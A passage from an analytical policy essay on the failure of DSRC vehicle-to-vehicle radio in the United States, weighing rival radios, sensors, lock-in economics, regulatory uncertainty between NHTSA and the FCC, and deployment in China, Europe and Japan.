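NHTSA's 2017 proposal required any other radio to interoperate with DSRC, so a carmaker that preferred C-V2X would have had to install a DSRC radio as well. The proposal also required alternatives to have a range of at least 300 metres. Skorup objected that the range requirement favoured long-range systems carrying little data over short-range systems carrying more, before anyone knew which would save more lives. A radio that reaches twice as far along a road has to share the channel with about twice as many cars.

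NHTSA had a good reason for the interoperability condition. Suppose every car has a radio, but half have DSRC and half have C-V2X. Two cars can exchange messages only if they have the same type, which would happen in half of encounters. The country would have paid to equip every car and got half the benefit. With an 80–20 split, cars could exchange messages in 68 per cent of encounters.

The condition would still have made the oldest radio a permanent requirement. Skorup draws a contrast with mobile phones but doesn't explain why phone companies avoided this problem. A phone call goes through a network, which can connect an old handset to a new one that uses a different kind of radio. Phone companies could therefore run a new generation alongside the old one, then switch the old one off. Two cars approaching a junction signal each other directly, with no network to translate between different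 radios. Templeton wanted more of the messages to go through servers on the phone network, which would solve the translation problem for warnings that can wait a second or two, such as news of a stalled car ahead.

### Sensors that protect the first buyer

Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, were a more serious rival than C-V2X because a carmaker could install them without waiting for anyone else. Templeton (who discloses that he advises a lidar company) compared the two approaches at low adoption. If 20 per cent of road users have V2V radios that work perfectly, the radios can detect a hazard in 4 per cent of encounters, because both parties need one. If 20 per cent of cars have sensors that work 80 per cent of the time, the sensors can detect a hazard in 16 per cent. Sensors also detect pedestrians, cyclists and deer, which will never all carry transmitters.

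Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, shows how fast such equipment can spread. In March 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, brokered a voluntary agreement with twenty carmakers that together held more than 99 per cent of the American market. The carmakers promised to make the system standard on nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). NHTSA expected this to be three years faster than regulation.

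The agreement set a low bar. A car qualified if automatic braking cut its speed by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. In 2017, according to NHTSA, 56 per cent of Toyota's vehicles had the system, compared with 20 per cent of General Motors' and 2 per cent of Ford's. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that ten companies had fitted it to more than 95 per cent of their vehicles, while five were still below half. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all twenty had passed 95 per cent, and cites research finding that the technology, combined with a warning, halves rear-end crashes.

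A legal requirement came only after most of this had happened. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that sets much harder tests, including avoiding pedestrians and vehicles ahead, but lets carmakers choose the sensors. It later turned down a request to add V2X to the rule (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Opponents challenged the rule in court, but their case is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

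On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency said the braking systems in 2025 models struggle at high speed and in poor light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary.

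NHTSA's administrator explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". An agency can therefore misjudge future progress even when it names no technology, and it can expect too much as well as too little. But NHTSA can easily correct this mistake by moving a date, which doesn't make anyone's existing brakes useless. Changing the radio in a V2V mandate would leave cars with the old radio unable to communicate with newer ones.

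Emergency braking replaced only part of what V2V was meant to do. It works best against rear-end crashes, which are common but much less deadly than the crossing and turning crashes that NHTSA had used to justify V2V.

Templeton accepts that V2V has an advantage with hidden cross traffic and when a car hidden behind a larger vehicle brakes suddenly, but he thinks these cases are too rare to justify the cost. For drivers who run red lights, he suggests that cameras on the traffic signals could spot them and turn every light red, which would also protect people in cars without radios. But elsewhere in the same essay he dismisses radio messages from traffic lights because, he says, towns have no money for the equipment.

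He also argues that V2V could never add much to a self-driving car, because the car has to be safe enough without it before anyone will let it on the road. This holds only if "safe enough" means close to perfect, and the argument is much weaker for cars with human drivers, who miss a great deal.

The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 Band* (2024), which rejected an appeal from carmakers, cited sensors to justify taking spectrum away from vehicles. It listed functions that radar, lidar and cameras had taken over, such as detecting vehicles or objects, lane-merging alerts and emergency braking. The list doesn't include warnings about cross traffic behind a building. The FCC kept 30 megahertz for vehicle radio, so it was arguing that cars needed less spectrum, not that sensors had made V2V pointless.

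### Data networks and television

Brock and Scherber supported their argument with cases in which governments chose a standard and then had to abandon it. The case closest to V2V is the contest over how computers on different networks should exchange data. An international committee began work in 1977 on a design called Open Systems Interconnection and approved its basic framework in 1983. The American government wrote a detailed version, GOSIP, and from August 1990 required federal agencies to buy compatible products.

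Academic researchers with military funding had meanwhile developed TCP/IP, the rules the internet now runs on. They published the main ideas in 1974 and used them to connect different kinds of network in 1977. They adopted a standard only after someone had made it work, while the international committee specified the framework first and left others to build it. TCP/IP products multiplied, GOSIP products appeared slowly, and the government dropped its requirement in 1995. In 1991 Louis Pouzin, a pioneer of computer networks, still expected the official design to win.

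This is good evidence that experts can misjudge a standard even late in the contest. It is weaker evidence against government involvement, because public money also paid for TCP/IP, the winner. Arpanet, the military-funded network that grew into the internet, also switched to TCP/IP by a central decision at the start of 1983, without waiting for each site to find the change worthwhile. By then its users already had working software for it.

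The FCC tested two colour television systems and in 1950 approved the one from CBS, which had performed better. But existing black-and-white sets couldn't show CBS's colour broadcasts, so any programme in colour lost nearly its whole audience. RCA kept working on a system that both colour and black-and-white sets could receive, and at the end of 1953 the FCC switched to it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Leave Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication to Innovators, Not Regulators* (2017) repeated this example as part of the government's "bad track record". Yet the FCC corrected its mistake in three years by choosing another single standard, and colour television eventually spread using that standard. Skorup complains that American broadcast standards then barely changed for over sixty years, but viewers may have liked being able to keep their sets.

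High-definition television is better evidence for waiting. Japan and Europe each backed an analogue system in the 1980s and later abandoned it. The United States was slower, and by the time it invited proposals for testing in 1991, digital broadcasting had become practical. The standard the FCC adopted in 1996 contained several options, and manufacturers agreed to build sets that could receive all of them. Brock and Scherber note that this would have been too expensive before electronics became cheap. Every car could similarly have carried both DSRC and C-V2X radios, at a higher price.

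### The argument over lock-in

Hagemann and Skorup both warned that a mandate would lock in an old technology. Economists had been arguing since the 1980s about how often that happens without a mandate. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traced the standard keyboard to the jamming of type bars in early typewriters. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned the layout the offices used. According to David, this continued even though US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would pay for itself within ten days.

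Brian Arthur modeled this idea mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Some prefer technology A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is worth an extra $100 to them, and each earlier sale of a technology adds $10 to its value. Once A is more than ten sales ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, so its lead can only grow. In Arthur's model one technology is certain to take over eventually, but the chance order of early buyers can decide which, and it may be the worse one.

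Stanley Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had not compared similar groups of typists, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A 1956 test for the federal government's General Services Administration found no case for retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak's keyboard, its survival is no evidence that markets get stuck with bad standards. In a later paper that Brock and Scherber quote, Liebowitz and Margolis asked for strong evidence before anyone concluded that a market had chosen wrongly.

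The criticism of the keyboard example is persuasive, but a bad example doesn't refute Arthur's model. The model shows that markets can lock in a clearly worse technology, though it doesn't establish how often this happens. Brock and Scherber's advice to wait is fairly safe if such lock-in is rare, but risky if it is common, because carmakers might settle on a poor radio even without government involvement.

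A legal mandate also removes the escape that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on, because no firm can profit from moving people to something better if the law requires the old product. In *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987), David compared public agencies to blind giants because they have the most power over a technology at the start, when they know least about it.

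DSRC never reached that kind of lock-in. The FCC could replace it in 2020 with little harm to drivers because so few had bought it. Under NHTSA's proposed timetable, about 66 million vehicles would have had DSRC radios by 2025. Changing to C-V2X then would have meant abandoning the owners of those vehicles or fitting two radios to new cars for many years.

### The years before the rivals arrived

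Competition from better technology can't explain why carmakers did not adopt DSRC in its first ten years. The FCC had its detailed rules in place by 2004, but C-V2X had no finished standard until 2016, and emergency braking was still uncommon at several large carmakers in 2017.

Mobile phones explain more of that period. When the FCC reserved the band, supporters listed 32 services that DSRC might provide, including map and music updates, parking payments and route guidance. Templeton says DSRC's designers hoped that internet-like services would give people a reason to buy a radio before other cars had one. Phone networks offered such services first, which left DSRC with collision warnings, and those were worth almost nothing to early buyers. Being overtaken therefore made the waiting problem worse, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

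American carmakers have been slow to install the newer C-V2X radio too, which suggests that DSRC's main fault wasn't its age, although the FCC's final rules for C-V2X date only from 2024. C-V2X is also becoming outdated. Autotalks describes a second generation based on 5G, and a car with only the first-generation radio can't decode the second generation's direct messages.

Neutrality would also have had a drawback, because while two incompatible radios compete, a carmaker has an extra reason to wait, since it might choose the loser. Autotalks, which has an interest in selling to both sides, reports that DSRC is in use on roads in Austria and Germany and in Volkswagen models sold in Europe, while China is deploying C-V2X.

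A widely adopted but outdated standard can still be better than a modern one that nobody uses. At the pace NHTSA projected, a mandate that took effect in 2012 would have put DSRC in about 56 per cent of cars by 2021, and both cars would have had a radio in 31 per cent of encounters. Templeton's 1995 phone would be a nuisance today because people now want phones to do far more, but a car still needs to send the same few details ten times a second, and C-V2X uses the same messages as DSRC. Ageing DSRC radios would probably have prevented many more crashes than the handful of newer radios now in use, unless the crowding and position errors that Booz Allen found had proved too hard to fix.

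## The case that changing government decisions stopped investment

A carmaker deciding in 2015 whether to fit DSRC radios had to guess what two federal bodies would do over the next decade. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, wanted the 5.9 GHz band for road safety. The FCC, which has a legal duty to put spectrum to its best use, had begun to ask whether Wi-Fi would be a better use of the band. Of the two, only the department could require radios in cars, but it relied on the FCC to reserve frequencies for them. According to the drift explanation, carmakers held back because they couldn't tell which rules would apply once their cars were on the road.

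### How doubt about a rule changes the sums

Suppose a radio costs a carmaker $300 to fit and will bring in $400 only if the rules it depends on survive. A carmaker that is 90 per cent confident in the rules expects $360 on average, so it fits the radio. One that is 50 per cent confident expects $200 from the same radio at the same price, so it doesn't. The break-even point is 75 per cent, because 0.75 × $400 is $300.

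The overall chance of success can fall below the required 75 per cent even when each decision is likely to go the right way. Suppose the FCC must keep the band, NHTSA must finish its mandate, and the courts must uphold both. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The expected return falls to $292, so a carmaker that thought each body fairly reliable would still not fit the radio.

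Waiting can also be more profitable than fitting a radio that would probably pay for itself. If a carmaker is 90 per cent confident that the rules will survive, fitting the radio now gains it $60 on average. If it waits until the rules are certain, it spends the $300 only if they survive, so it has a 90 per cent chance of making $100 and otherwise loses nothing. That averages $90, so the carmaker should wait unless the delay costs it more than $30 per radio. The same reasoning applies whenever an agency opens another review, so a string of reviews can put off investment for years without any agency rejecting the technology.

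The example assumes the $400, which hides a weakness in the drift explanation. In the earlier adoption example, a radio was worth only $100 to its buyer when one car in ten had one, and greater confidence in the rules would not raise that value. Stable rules would have helped most by making a mandate believable, because each firm could then have expected its rivals to fit radios too. Doubts about the mandate may therefore have mattered more than doubts about the spectrum.

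### Open questions, 2013 to 2019

The FCC left the band alone for most of the decade after it finished its detailed DSRC rules in 2004. In 2012 Congress ordered a study of sharing the band, and in February 2013, six months into the Ann Arbor trial, the FCC proposed to let in Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices. In 2016 it asked for new comments on how sharing might work. Under one scheme, Wi-Fi devices would listen for DSRC and yield to it. Under another, vehicles would keep 30 megahertz for safety messages and share the other 45 with Wi-Fi. A carmaker could reasonably conclude that the band would probably survive in some form, but it could not tell which channels its radios could use.

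NHTSA's proposal to require V2V spent 331 days in White House review, where the normal limit is 90. It appeared in the Federal Register eight days before a new president took office. NHTSA asked what sharing the band would mean for V2V. According to its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register, about twenty automotive organisations answered, and most agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the FCC changed the rules for the band. They said this more than three years before the FCC split the band, so the industry did not invent the concern afterwards.

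In November 2017 the Associated Press reported that the new administration had quietly dropped the mandate. The department replied that it had made no final decision. For the next six years, NHTSA neither finished the rule nor withdrew it. The delay was arguably worse for carmakers than a clear refusal, because they risked wasting money if they prepared for V2V and having to add it at short notice if they didn't.

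The department also stopped defending the radio it had chosen. *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021), a guide for public agencies, describes a national debate over whether to adopt DSRC, C-V2X or both, in which the department "took a neutral stance". Meanwhile, the cable industry and some wireless companies were lobbying the FCC for more Wi-Fi spectrum. The department's neutrality therefore added to the uncertainty caused by its dispute with the FCC.

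Firms that preferred C-V2X were no better off, because the FCC's rules allowed only DSRC in the band. On 21 November 2018, the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA) asked for a waiver so that its members could deploy C-V2X in the top 20 megahertz. The FCC invited comments two weeks later (*Office of Engineering and Technology and Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Seek Comment*, 2018) but did not grant the request. In 2025 it dismissed the C-V2X waiver petitions that were still unresolved. It filed that order partly under the 2018 petition's docket number, so 5GAA's petition was apparently among those dismissed, more than six years after it was submitted.

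Of the carmakers, Toyota explained its reasons most directly. In April 2018 it announced that from 2021 it would start fitting DSRC to cars sold in the United States. A year later it halted the plan. According to Reuters, Toyota said it needed a greater commitment from the rest of the industry and federal support for keeping the band for DSRC. Toyota's statement supports both explanations, since the lack of industry commitment is the waiting problem that NHTSA had described and the lack of federal support is drift. Toyota also wanted the FCC to preserve the band, which gave it a reason to emphasize that issue.

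### The split and the four years after it

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao objected to a draft of the FCC's proposal on 20 November 2019. On 10 December, FCC staff stopped accepting applications for new, expanded or renewed DSRC installations, to prevent a rush. The FCC adopted the proposal two days later, despite Chao's objection.

In March 2020, the department's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, complained in a letter to the FCC that the proposal was "essentially unchanged" from the draft. He wrote that the freeze was blocking equipment that was ready to install and complied fully with the rules, and that the plan would strand the investments of those who had already deployed V2X. The department's early tests suggested that Wi-Fi in the lower part of the band would interfere with vehicle radios in the upper part. The department wanted to keep all 75 megahertz and suggested a negotiated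 rulemaking, in which an agency brings opposing sides together to work out a rule.

State governments sided with the department. Transport authorities from all fifty states signed a joint letter asking the FCC to preserve the band. Colorado, which had almost 200 V2X devices in place and expected to triple that number, called the uncertainty "concerning".

The FCC adopted the split in November 2020, reasoning that the pandemic had made home Wi-Fi more important and that many existing routers could use the new frequencies after a software update (Federal Register, 2021). Under the 2019 proposal, DSRC would have lost most of its channels but might have kept a place in the remaining 30 megahertz. The final order, issued less than a year later, gave all 30 to C-V2X, so carmakers that had invested in DSRC would no longer be able to use it.

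However, the order did not set a closing date for DSRC or technical rules for C-V2X, and the FCC took four more years to set them. In the meantime, a carmaker could fit DSRC, which the FCC had decided to end, or ask for special permission to use C-V2X. Carmakers asked the FCC in June 2021 to return the lower 45 megahertz, and the FCC did not reject their request until March 2024.

Ford, Audi, Jaguar Land Rover, the Utah and Virginia transport departments and nine equipment companies jointly applied for C-V2X waivers on 13 December 2021. FCC staff approved them sixteen months later in *Request for Waiver of 5.9 GHz Band Rules to Permit Initial Deployment* (2023). They reasoned that a refusal would "further entrench" DSRC and make firms spend money on an outdated radio while developing its replacement. The carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had asked for a quick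 decision so that its members could include C-V2X in new models "at the design stage". USDOT, the federal transport department, said the waiver gave the industry "the certainty needed" to bring C-V2X to market.

This was an exaggeration, because everyone who received a waiver had to promise to comply with whatever final rules the FCC adopted. A firm that put C-V2X in its cars in 2023 was taking the same kind of risk as DSRC's early users, though a smaller one. Communications Daily's *FCC Issues More C-V2X Waivers as Final Rule Proves Elusive* (2024) reported that the FCC was still issuing waivers a year later. By January 2025, 28 licensees had them. The risk did not materialize, because the final rules were compatible with the waivers and the FCC let firms keep using and selling the equipment.

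NHTSA withdrew its proposed V2V mandate in November 2023, partly because of the FCC's changes to the band. It said it would need significant further analysis even to decide whether a V2V standard was appropriate. This is the clearest example of one agency's decision undoing another's plan. But the proposal had already been pending at NHTSA for nearly four years when the FCC voted to split the band. The vote made the mandate much harder to finish, but it can't explain why NHTSA missed its target of finishing by 2019. The threat of a vote might explain some of that delay.

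### The court case and the five million radios

ITS America and the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials sued the FCC to recover the lower 45 megahertz. They did not ask the court to bring back DSRC, and Walker noted in the ruling that they wanted to keep the part of the order that dealt with technology. By then, even the industry evidently objected to the amount of spectrum more than the choice of radio.

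The challengers argued that the 1998 act had limited the FCC's power over this band. The court disagreed. The act required the FCC to consider the needs of vehicle systems and consult the Department of Transportation, and the FCC had consulted the department by sending it advance copies of the proposal and the final order. The department objected both times, but it had no veto. By the time the court ruled, the government's position had changed, and the Justice Department, acting for the whole executive branch, including the Department of Transportation, had joined the FCC in defending the split.

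The FCC supported its view that 30 megahertz was enough with the department's own 2017 analysis, which had found that safety applications that could prevent a large proportion of crashes might need only 10 megahertz. The original plan for the band had set aside only 20 of its 75 megahertz for avoiding collisions and protecting life. The challengers said future services would need more, but the court accepted the FCC's view that those services were too uncertain to justify reserving spectrum for them. A carmaker that wanted only to provide crash warnings therefore lost little useful spectrum in 2020, but it would have to change radios.

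The industry had also proposed that the FCC require it to commit to building five million V2X devices in five years, which would have ensured that somebody used the band. The challengers said the FCC had acted unlawfully by failing to address this alternative. The court replied that an agency has to consider only "significant and viable" alternatives, and the offer didn't answer one of the FCC's main concerns. The FCC believed that vehicles would not need all 75 megahertz even if V2X were fully developed, and a promise to build more devices did not address that. The court did not say that the offer was insincere or too small.

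The offer is some evidence for the drift explanation, because it suggests that firms would have invested if the FCC had guaranteed the band. At $300 each, five million devices would have cost $1.5 billion. But the industry made the offer only when it was about to lose the spectrum, more than twenty years after receiving it. The offer was also too small to get the network going. Even if all the devices had gone into cars, only about 1 in 2,300 encounters between two cars would have involved two equipped cars. The firms may have expected to build many more devices later, but they didn't offer to commit to that.

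The ruling also showed that a spectrum reservation guarantees little. The court said the FCC could not have reserved the band on 31 December 1999 and arbitrarily taken it all away the next day, because an agency needs good reasons to reverse itself. Twenty years of growing demand for Wi-Fi and disappointing progress in vehicle radio gave the FCC those reasons. The FCC can also change a licence as long as the holder can still "provide essentially the same services", even if the holder has to buy new equipment. The law protects investors against arbitrary changes, but cars stay in use for so long that many good reasons for a change could arise in that time.

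### Compensation for early users

Utah's transport department, one of the most active users of DSRC, told the FCC that early users should not have to pay to replace their systems. It argued that the makers and users of Wi-Fi equipment should pay, since they would benefit. It cited the mid-1990s, when microwave licensees received compensation after new mobile phone services forced them out of another band. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the Institute of Transportation Engineers made similar requests.

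The cable industry's trade body, NCTA, objected that there was no reasonable way to collect the money. A mobile phone company holds a licence, so the FCC can easily identify and bill it, but anyone can buy a Wi-Fi router without one. NCTA also thought it unfair to charge schools, libraries and hospitals for access to the band after DSRC licensees had "failed to make meaningful use of the band for 20 years". Two public-interest groups, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, opposed paying people back for investing in a technology that had failed.

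The FCC agreed with the objectors. It quoted the Supreme Court's statement that "[n]o licensee obtains any vested interest in any frequency", and found nothing in the law that required it to pay when it changed a licence. It added that some users were already moving to C-V2X, and that they had had years of warning to budget for new equipment.

The FCC estimated the public benefits of the new arrangement at $17.2 billion, and thought that moving vehicle services would probably cost less than $500 million. Even at $500 million, full compensation would have equalled less than 3 per cent of the benefits. Collecting the money from Wi-Fi users would have been difficult, but Congress could have paid from general taxation.

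Firms choose technologies more carefully when they bear their own losses, which is a good argument against compensation. The argument is weaker when the government chose the technology and users had no legal alternative in that band. Until the C-V2X rules took effect in February 2025, anyone who wanted to use the band for V2X had to buy DSRC unless they had special permission. Refusing to compensate DSRC buyers probably made the next government-backed standard look riskier to potential early adopters, although nobody seems to have measured this effect.

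### The closing date

The FCC counted DSRC's last two years from 13 December 2024, when the final rules appeared in the Federal Register, instead of from 11 February 2025, when they took effect. Two years from publication is Sunday 13 December 2026, but the FCC's guidance to licensees and 5GAA's industry guide, *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025), both give the date as Monday 14 December.

The deadline was still in place in the first week of December 2026. The FCC's next public meeting is on 17 December, three days after the DSRC deadline, and the agenda in the law firm Wiley Rein's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention vehicle radio. FCC staff can waive deadlines without a meeting, and have done so in this band before. In July 2022 licences expired automatically if their holders had not confirmed that they had left the lower 45 megahertz. In February 2025 staff reinstated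 the licences of those who had left on time, and gave them until May to send in the paperwork. There is no sign of a similar waiver for DSRC itself.

The deadline is strict for roadside units, and the FCC will delete their DSRC registrations on that day. The FCC has given owners of in-vehicle units some flexibility over when to stop using them, because it expects few to remain in use and doubts that they will cause much interference.

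### Whether the empty band was a cause or a result

The FCC replied to the charge that it had undermined DSRC by saying that almost nobody was using the band. It said in the Federal Register that supporters of V2X had been asking it for years to keep the spectrum for future services, with "no discernable change in the marketplace", and that their arguments had lost credibility. On this account, the policy changes were a response to DSRC's failure rather than its cause.

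The FCC's argument is partly circular. If carmakers stayed away because they feared losing the band, the FCC took spectrum from them for a failure it had helped cause. But this criticism doesn't apply to the FCC's other reason for splitting the band, that vehicles needed only 30 megahertz. The FCC might have made the same decision even if a few million DSRC radios had been using the band, though banning the radios themselves would have been much harder.

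The order of events counts against the drift explanation. Between 2004 and 2012, the rules were in place and the FCC was not proposing to give the band to anyone else, yet carmakers sold no cars with DSRC. A dispute that began in 2013 can't have caused that. One possible reply is that the technology wasn't ready. The department said that the V2X industry had been developing since 2014, when critical safety tests were completed. By then the FCC had already proposed sharing the band, so carmakers never had a proven radio and a secure band at the same time. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the tests took so long. If carmakers had expected to make money from V2V, they could have paid for large trials themselves.

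State transport departments faced the same doubts about the band as carmakers, but some kept installing equipment through the dispute. Colorado was planning to triple its total even as it complained about the uncertainty. States didn't have to sell radios to anyone, they could use the equipment with their own vehicles and traffic lights, and federal grants were available. This suggests that doubts about the rules were not enough to stop investors who had another good reason to go ahead. But the state projects were tiny, and a state that loses 200 roadside units loses far less than a carmaker that has designed a radio into millions of cars.

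Carmakers' internal records would be better evidence than their statements to regulators. If a firm had budgeted for DSRC, ordered parts, and cancelled soon after a particular FCC or NHTSA announcement, the government's changing decisions would be the likely cause. If its planners had rejected DSRC in the quiet years before those changes because customers wouldn't pay for it, the changes would not explain the decision. Toyota's plan comes closest to the first pattern, but the timing doesn't fit neatly, since Toyota announced the plan after the press had already reported the mandate dead and stopped before the FCC had proposed the split.

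Carmakers' next decisions may be more informative. The rules for C-V2X have been final since February 2025, and the FCC has said it would normally expect carmakers to need at least two years to put new radios into large numbers of vehicles. If uncertainty about the band and the radio was the main obstacle, C-V2X should start appearing in ordinary American cars around 2027 without a mandate. If it is still rare in the early 2030s, the waiting problem and weak demand will look like better explanations. Even then, carmakers might say that after DSRC they no longer trust the FCC to keep its rules, which would be hard to disprove.

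## What became of vehicle radio after DSRC and in other countries

It is too soon to tell whether American carmakers held back because the rules were unsettled. Other countries made different choices, some of them years earlier. Those choices offer a rough test of the three explanations, although no country has yet had a law in force requiring carmakers to install the radios.

### The United States since 2024

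The U.S. government replaced its proposed mandate with a set of goals. The Department of Transportation published a draft national deployment plan in October 2023, and NHTSA withdrew the mandate the next month. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) announced the plan on 16 August 2024. When the FCC later finished its C-V2X rules, ITS America said in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) that road agencies and firms could now "move beyond temporary waivers".

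The plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, sets targets mainly for roads. By 2028, V2X should cover 20 per cent of the National Highway System, the country's network of major roads, and 25 per cent of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. By 2036, it should cover the whole highway system and 85 per cent of those junctions. No law requires carmakers to contribute. According to the department's briefing *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology*, the goals also include communications outside the 5.9 GHz band, so progress towards them does not necessarily mean that more cars have direct radios.

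FCC licensing records cover only roadside units, so they don't show how many cars have C-V2X, but public projects give some idea of the scale. *DoT releases national V2X plan*, from RCR Wireless, reported that the Federal Highway Administration had awarded nearly $60 million in V2X grants in several states. Maricopa County, Arizona, received $19.6 million of this to link 750 physical and virtual roadside units to about 400 vehicles belonging to bus operators, emergency services and freight companies.

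Four hundred vehicles will seldom meet each other in a large county, but each can use the roadside units from the first day. Money has gone first to uses that don't have to wait for more vehicles to be equipped.

Carmakers have taken part in trials. In *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, the Department of Transportation described demonstrations in Texas and Utah in which roadside equipment exchanged messages with cars whose manufacturers had built in the radios. During the Texas demonstration, it rained so hard that drivers could barely see the traffic lights, but the system kept sending the state of the signals to their cars. The department presented it as a milestone that the equipment worked with carmakers' own vehicles as well as with add-on units, which suggests that such cars were not yet common.

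Settled rules have so far brought public investment and demonstrations, but there is little sign that many ordinary cars have the radios. This isn't yet strong evidence against the drift explanation, because the FCC thought carmakers would need at least two years, and that period doesn't end until February 2027.

### China chose one radio but didn't require it

The Chinese government has chosen a vehicle radio technology, C-V2X, and promoted it without making it compulsory. National standards specify the version based on LTE, the fourth generation of mobile phone technology. These standards are only recommendations, and a new car can go on sale without meeting them, according to 范 (2026), *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*.

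In the first half of 2026, carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars in China with C-V2X radios as standard equipment. Deliveries of these cars had risen by 13.63 per cent in a year and made up 4.03 per cent of new cars. If 4.03 per cent of all cars on the road had the radios, both cars would be equipped in about 1 in 600 encounters between two cars. If deliveries kept growing at the same rate and total car sales stayed steady, the share of new cars with C-V2X would take nearly sixteen years to reach 30 per cent.

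Chinese carmakers had more roadside equipment to connect to than American ones did. In July 2024 five ministries named twenty pilot cities for a programme that links cars, roads and computing centres. By early 2026 the country had more than 11,000 roadside units, and one district of Beijing had 60 square kilometres of coverage. The ministries told operators of commercial vehicles in the pilot cities to get V2X fitted at the factory. For private cars, 范 reports that firms were unwilling to pay for a safety feature that buyers couldn't see.

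An executive at CICT Connected and Intelligent Technologies, which makes C-V2X equipment, told the newspaper that some carmakers thought the radio would attract fewer buyers than a big screen, and that it had become very cheap to install. The company has a commercial interest in saying the radio is cheap, but if the claim is true, price is not the main obstacle.

The Chinese figures count against the idea that DSRC failed mainly because it was the wrong radio, since China backed the newer one and it hasn't spread quickly there either. They also count against drift, because the government has not taken away the band or switched to a rival radio. Drift could still explain the slow uptake if carmakers expect a mandate and are waiting to see its technical details. The waiting problem and weak demand both fit better. Buyers who prefer a big screen may be right that the radio is worth less to them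 while 96 per cent of new cars lack one.

China has also tried rewarding carmakers for fitting radios. C-NCAP, the country's main safety-rating programme for new cars, already has three tests that involve C-V2X. Its 2027 edition will make them harder, add three more, and raise the required score for active safety from 70 to 80 per cent. The tests include a car crossing from behind an obstruction, as in the blind-junction example. A good rating helps sell a car even when few other cars have radios, so ratings can partly make up for the benefit the first buyers don't get. But the first three tests have not lifted the share of new cars with C-V2X above 4 per cent.

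The government now seems to be moving towards making C-V2X compulsory. In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft national standard that would require all new commercial coaches, lorries and tractor-trailer combinations to leave the factory with C-V2X, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. It would be China's first mandatory national standard for factory-fitted C-V2X. A person in the C-V2X business also told 范 that officials had started work on a compulsory standard for vehicles in general, with several dozen organisations in the working group. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one anonymous source in the industry that would sell the radios, but the draft for commercial vehicles makes the claim more believable.

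### Carmakers that went first in Europe and Japan

Volkswagen installed vehicle radios without being required to, which NHTSA had thought no carmaker would do. In March 2019 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, adopted a rule that made a Wi-Fi-based radio, closely related to DSRC, the common basis for direct messages between vehicles. Like the "if-equipped" option that NHTSA considered, the rule would have left carmakers free to install no radio. The governments of the member states rejected it that July, largely because of how it treated C-V2X. Volkswagen still made the Wi-Fi-based radio standard equipment in the new Golf, which it unveiled that October.

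This fits poorly with a strict version of the waiting explanation, and with drift too, since Volkswagen went ahead just after the rule had collapsed. It had some advantages a smaller firm would have lacked. It sells so many cars in Europe that they would sometimes come within radio range of each other, and roadside transmitters in Germany and Austria gave the cars other signals to receive. Volkswagen could start a network by itself, but it needed its rivals to join to make the network useful for preventing crashes.

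Volkswagen's main rivals did not adopt the same radio. European policy has since become technology-neutral, and 范 lists Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen itself among the carmakers that have chosen to move to C-V2X. New Volkswagens with only C-V2X could not exchange direct messages with the ones already on the road. A private company can therefore commit to a radio too early, just as a government can, but Volkswagen committed only its own cars, and other firms remained free to choose differently.

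Toyota voluntarily began selling cars with V2X in Japan even earlier, in 2015. They used a national system in the 760 MHz band, well below the frequencies that other countries use. Lower frequencies bend around buildings more easily, which helps at blind junctions. When Toyota announced its American DSRC plan in April 2018, it said that more than 100,000 of its Toyota and Lexus cars in Japan had the radio. That was fewer than one in 500 of the country's cars.

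Toyota was about as well placed as a single carmaker could be, since it sells more cars in Japan than any other firm and had its own country's spectrum to use. Its experience suggests that the hard part is getting other firms to join. Japan's separate band, at 760 MHz, may have made this harder by requiring equipment that was of no use elsewhere. Telecompaper reported in *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips* that the American chipmaker Qualcomm plans to support 760 MHz alongside 5.9 GHz, to reduce carmakers' need for special hardware in Japan. Japan is also working on standards for C-V2X.

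### South Korea's divided ministries

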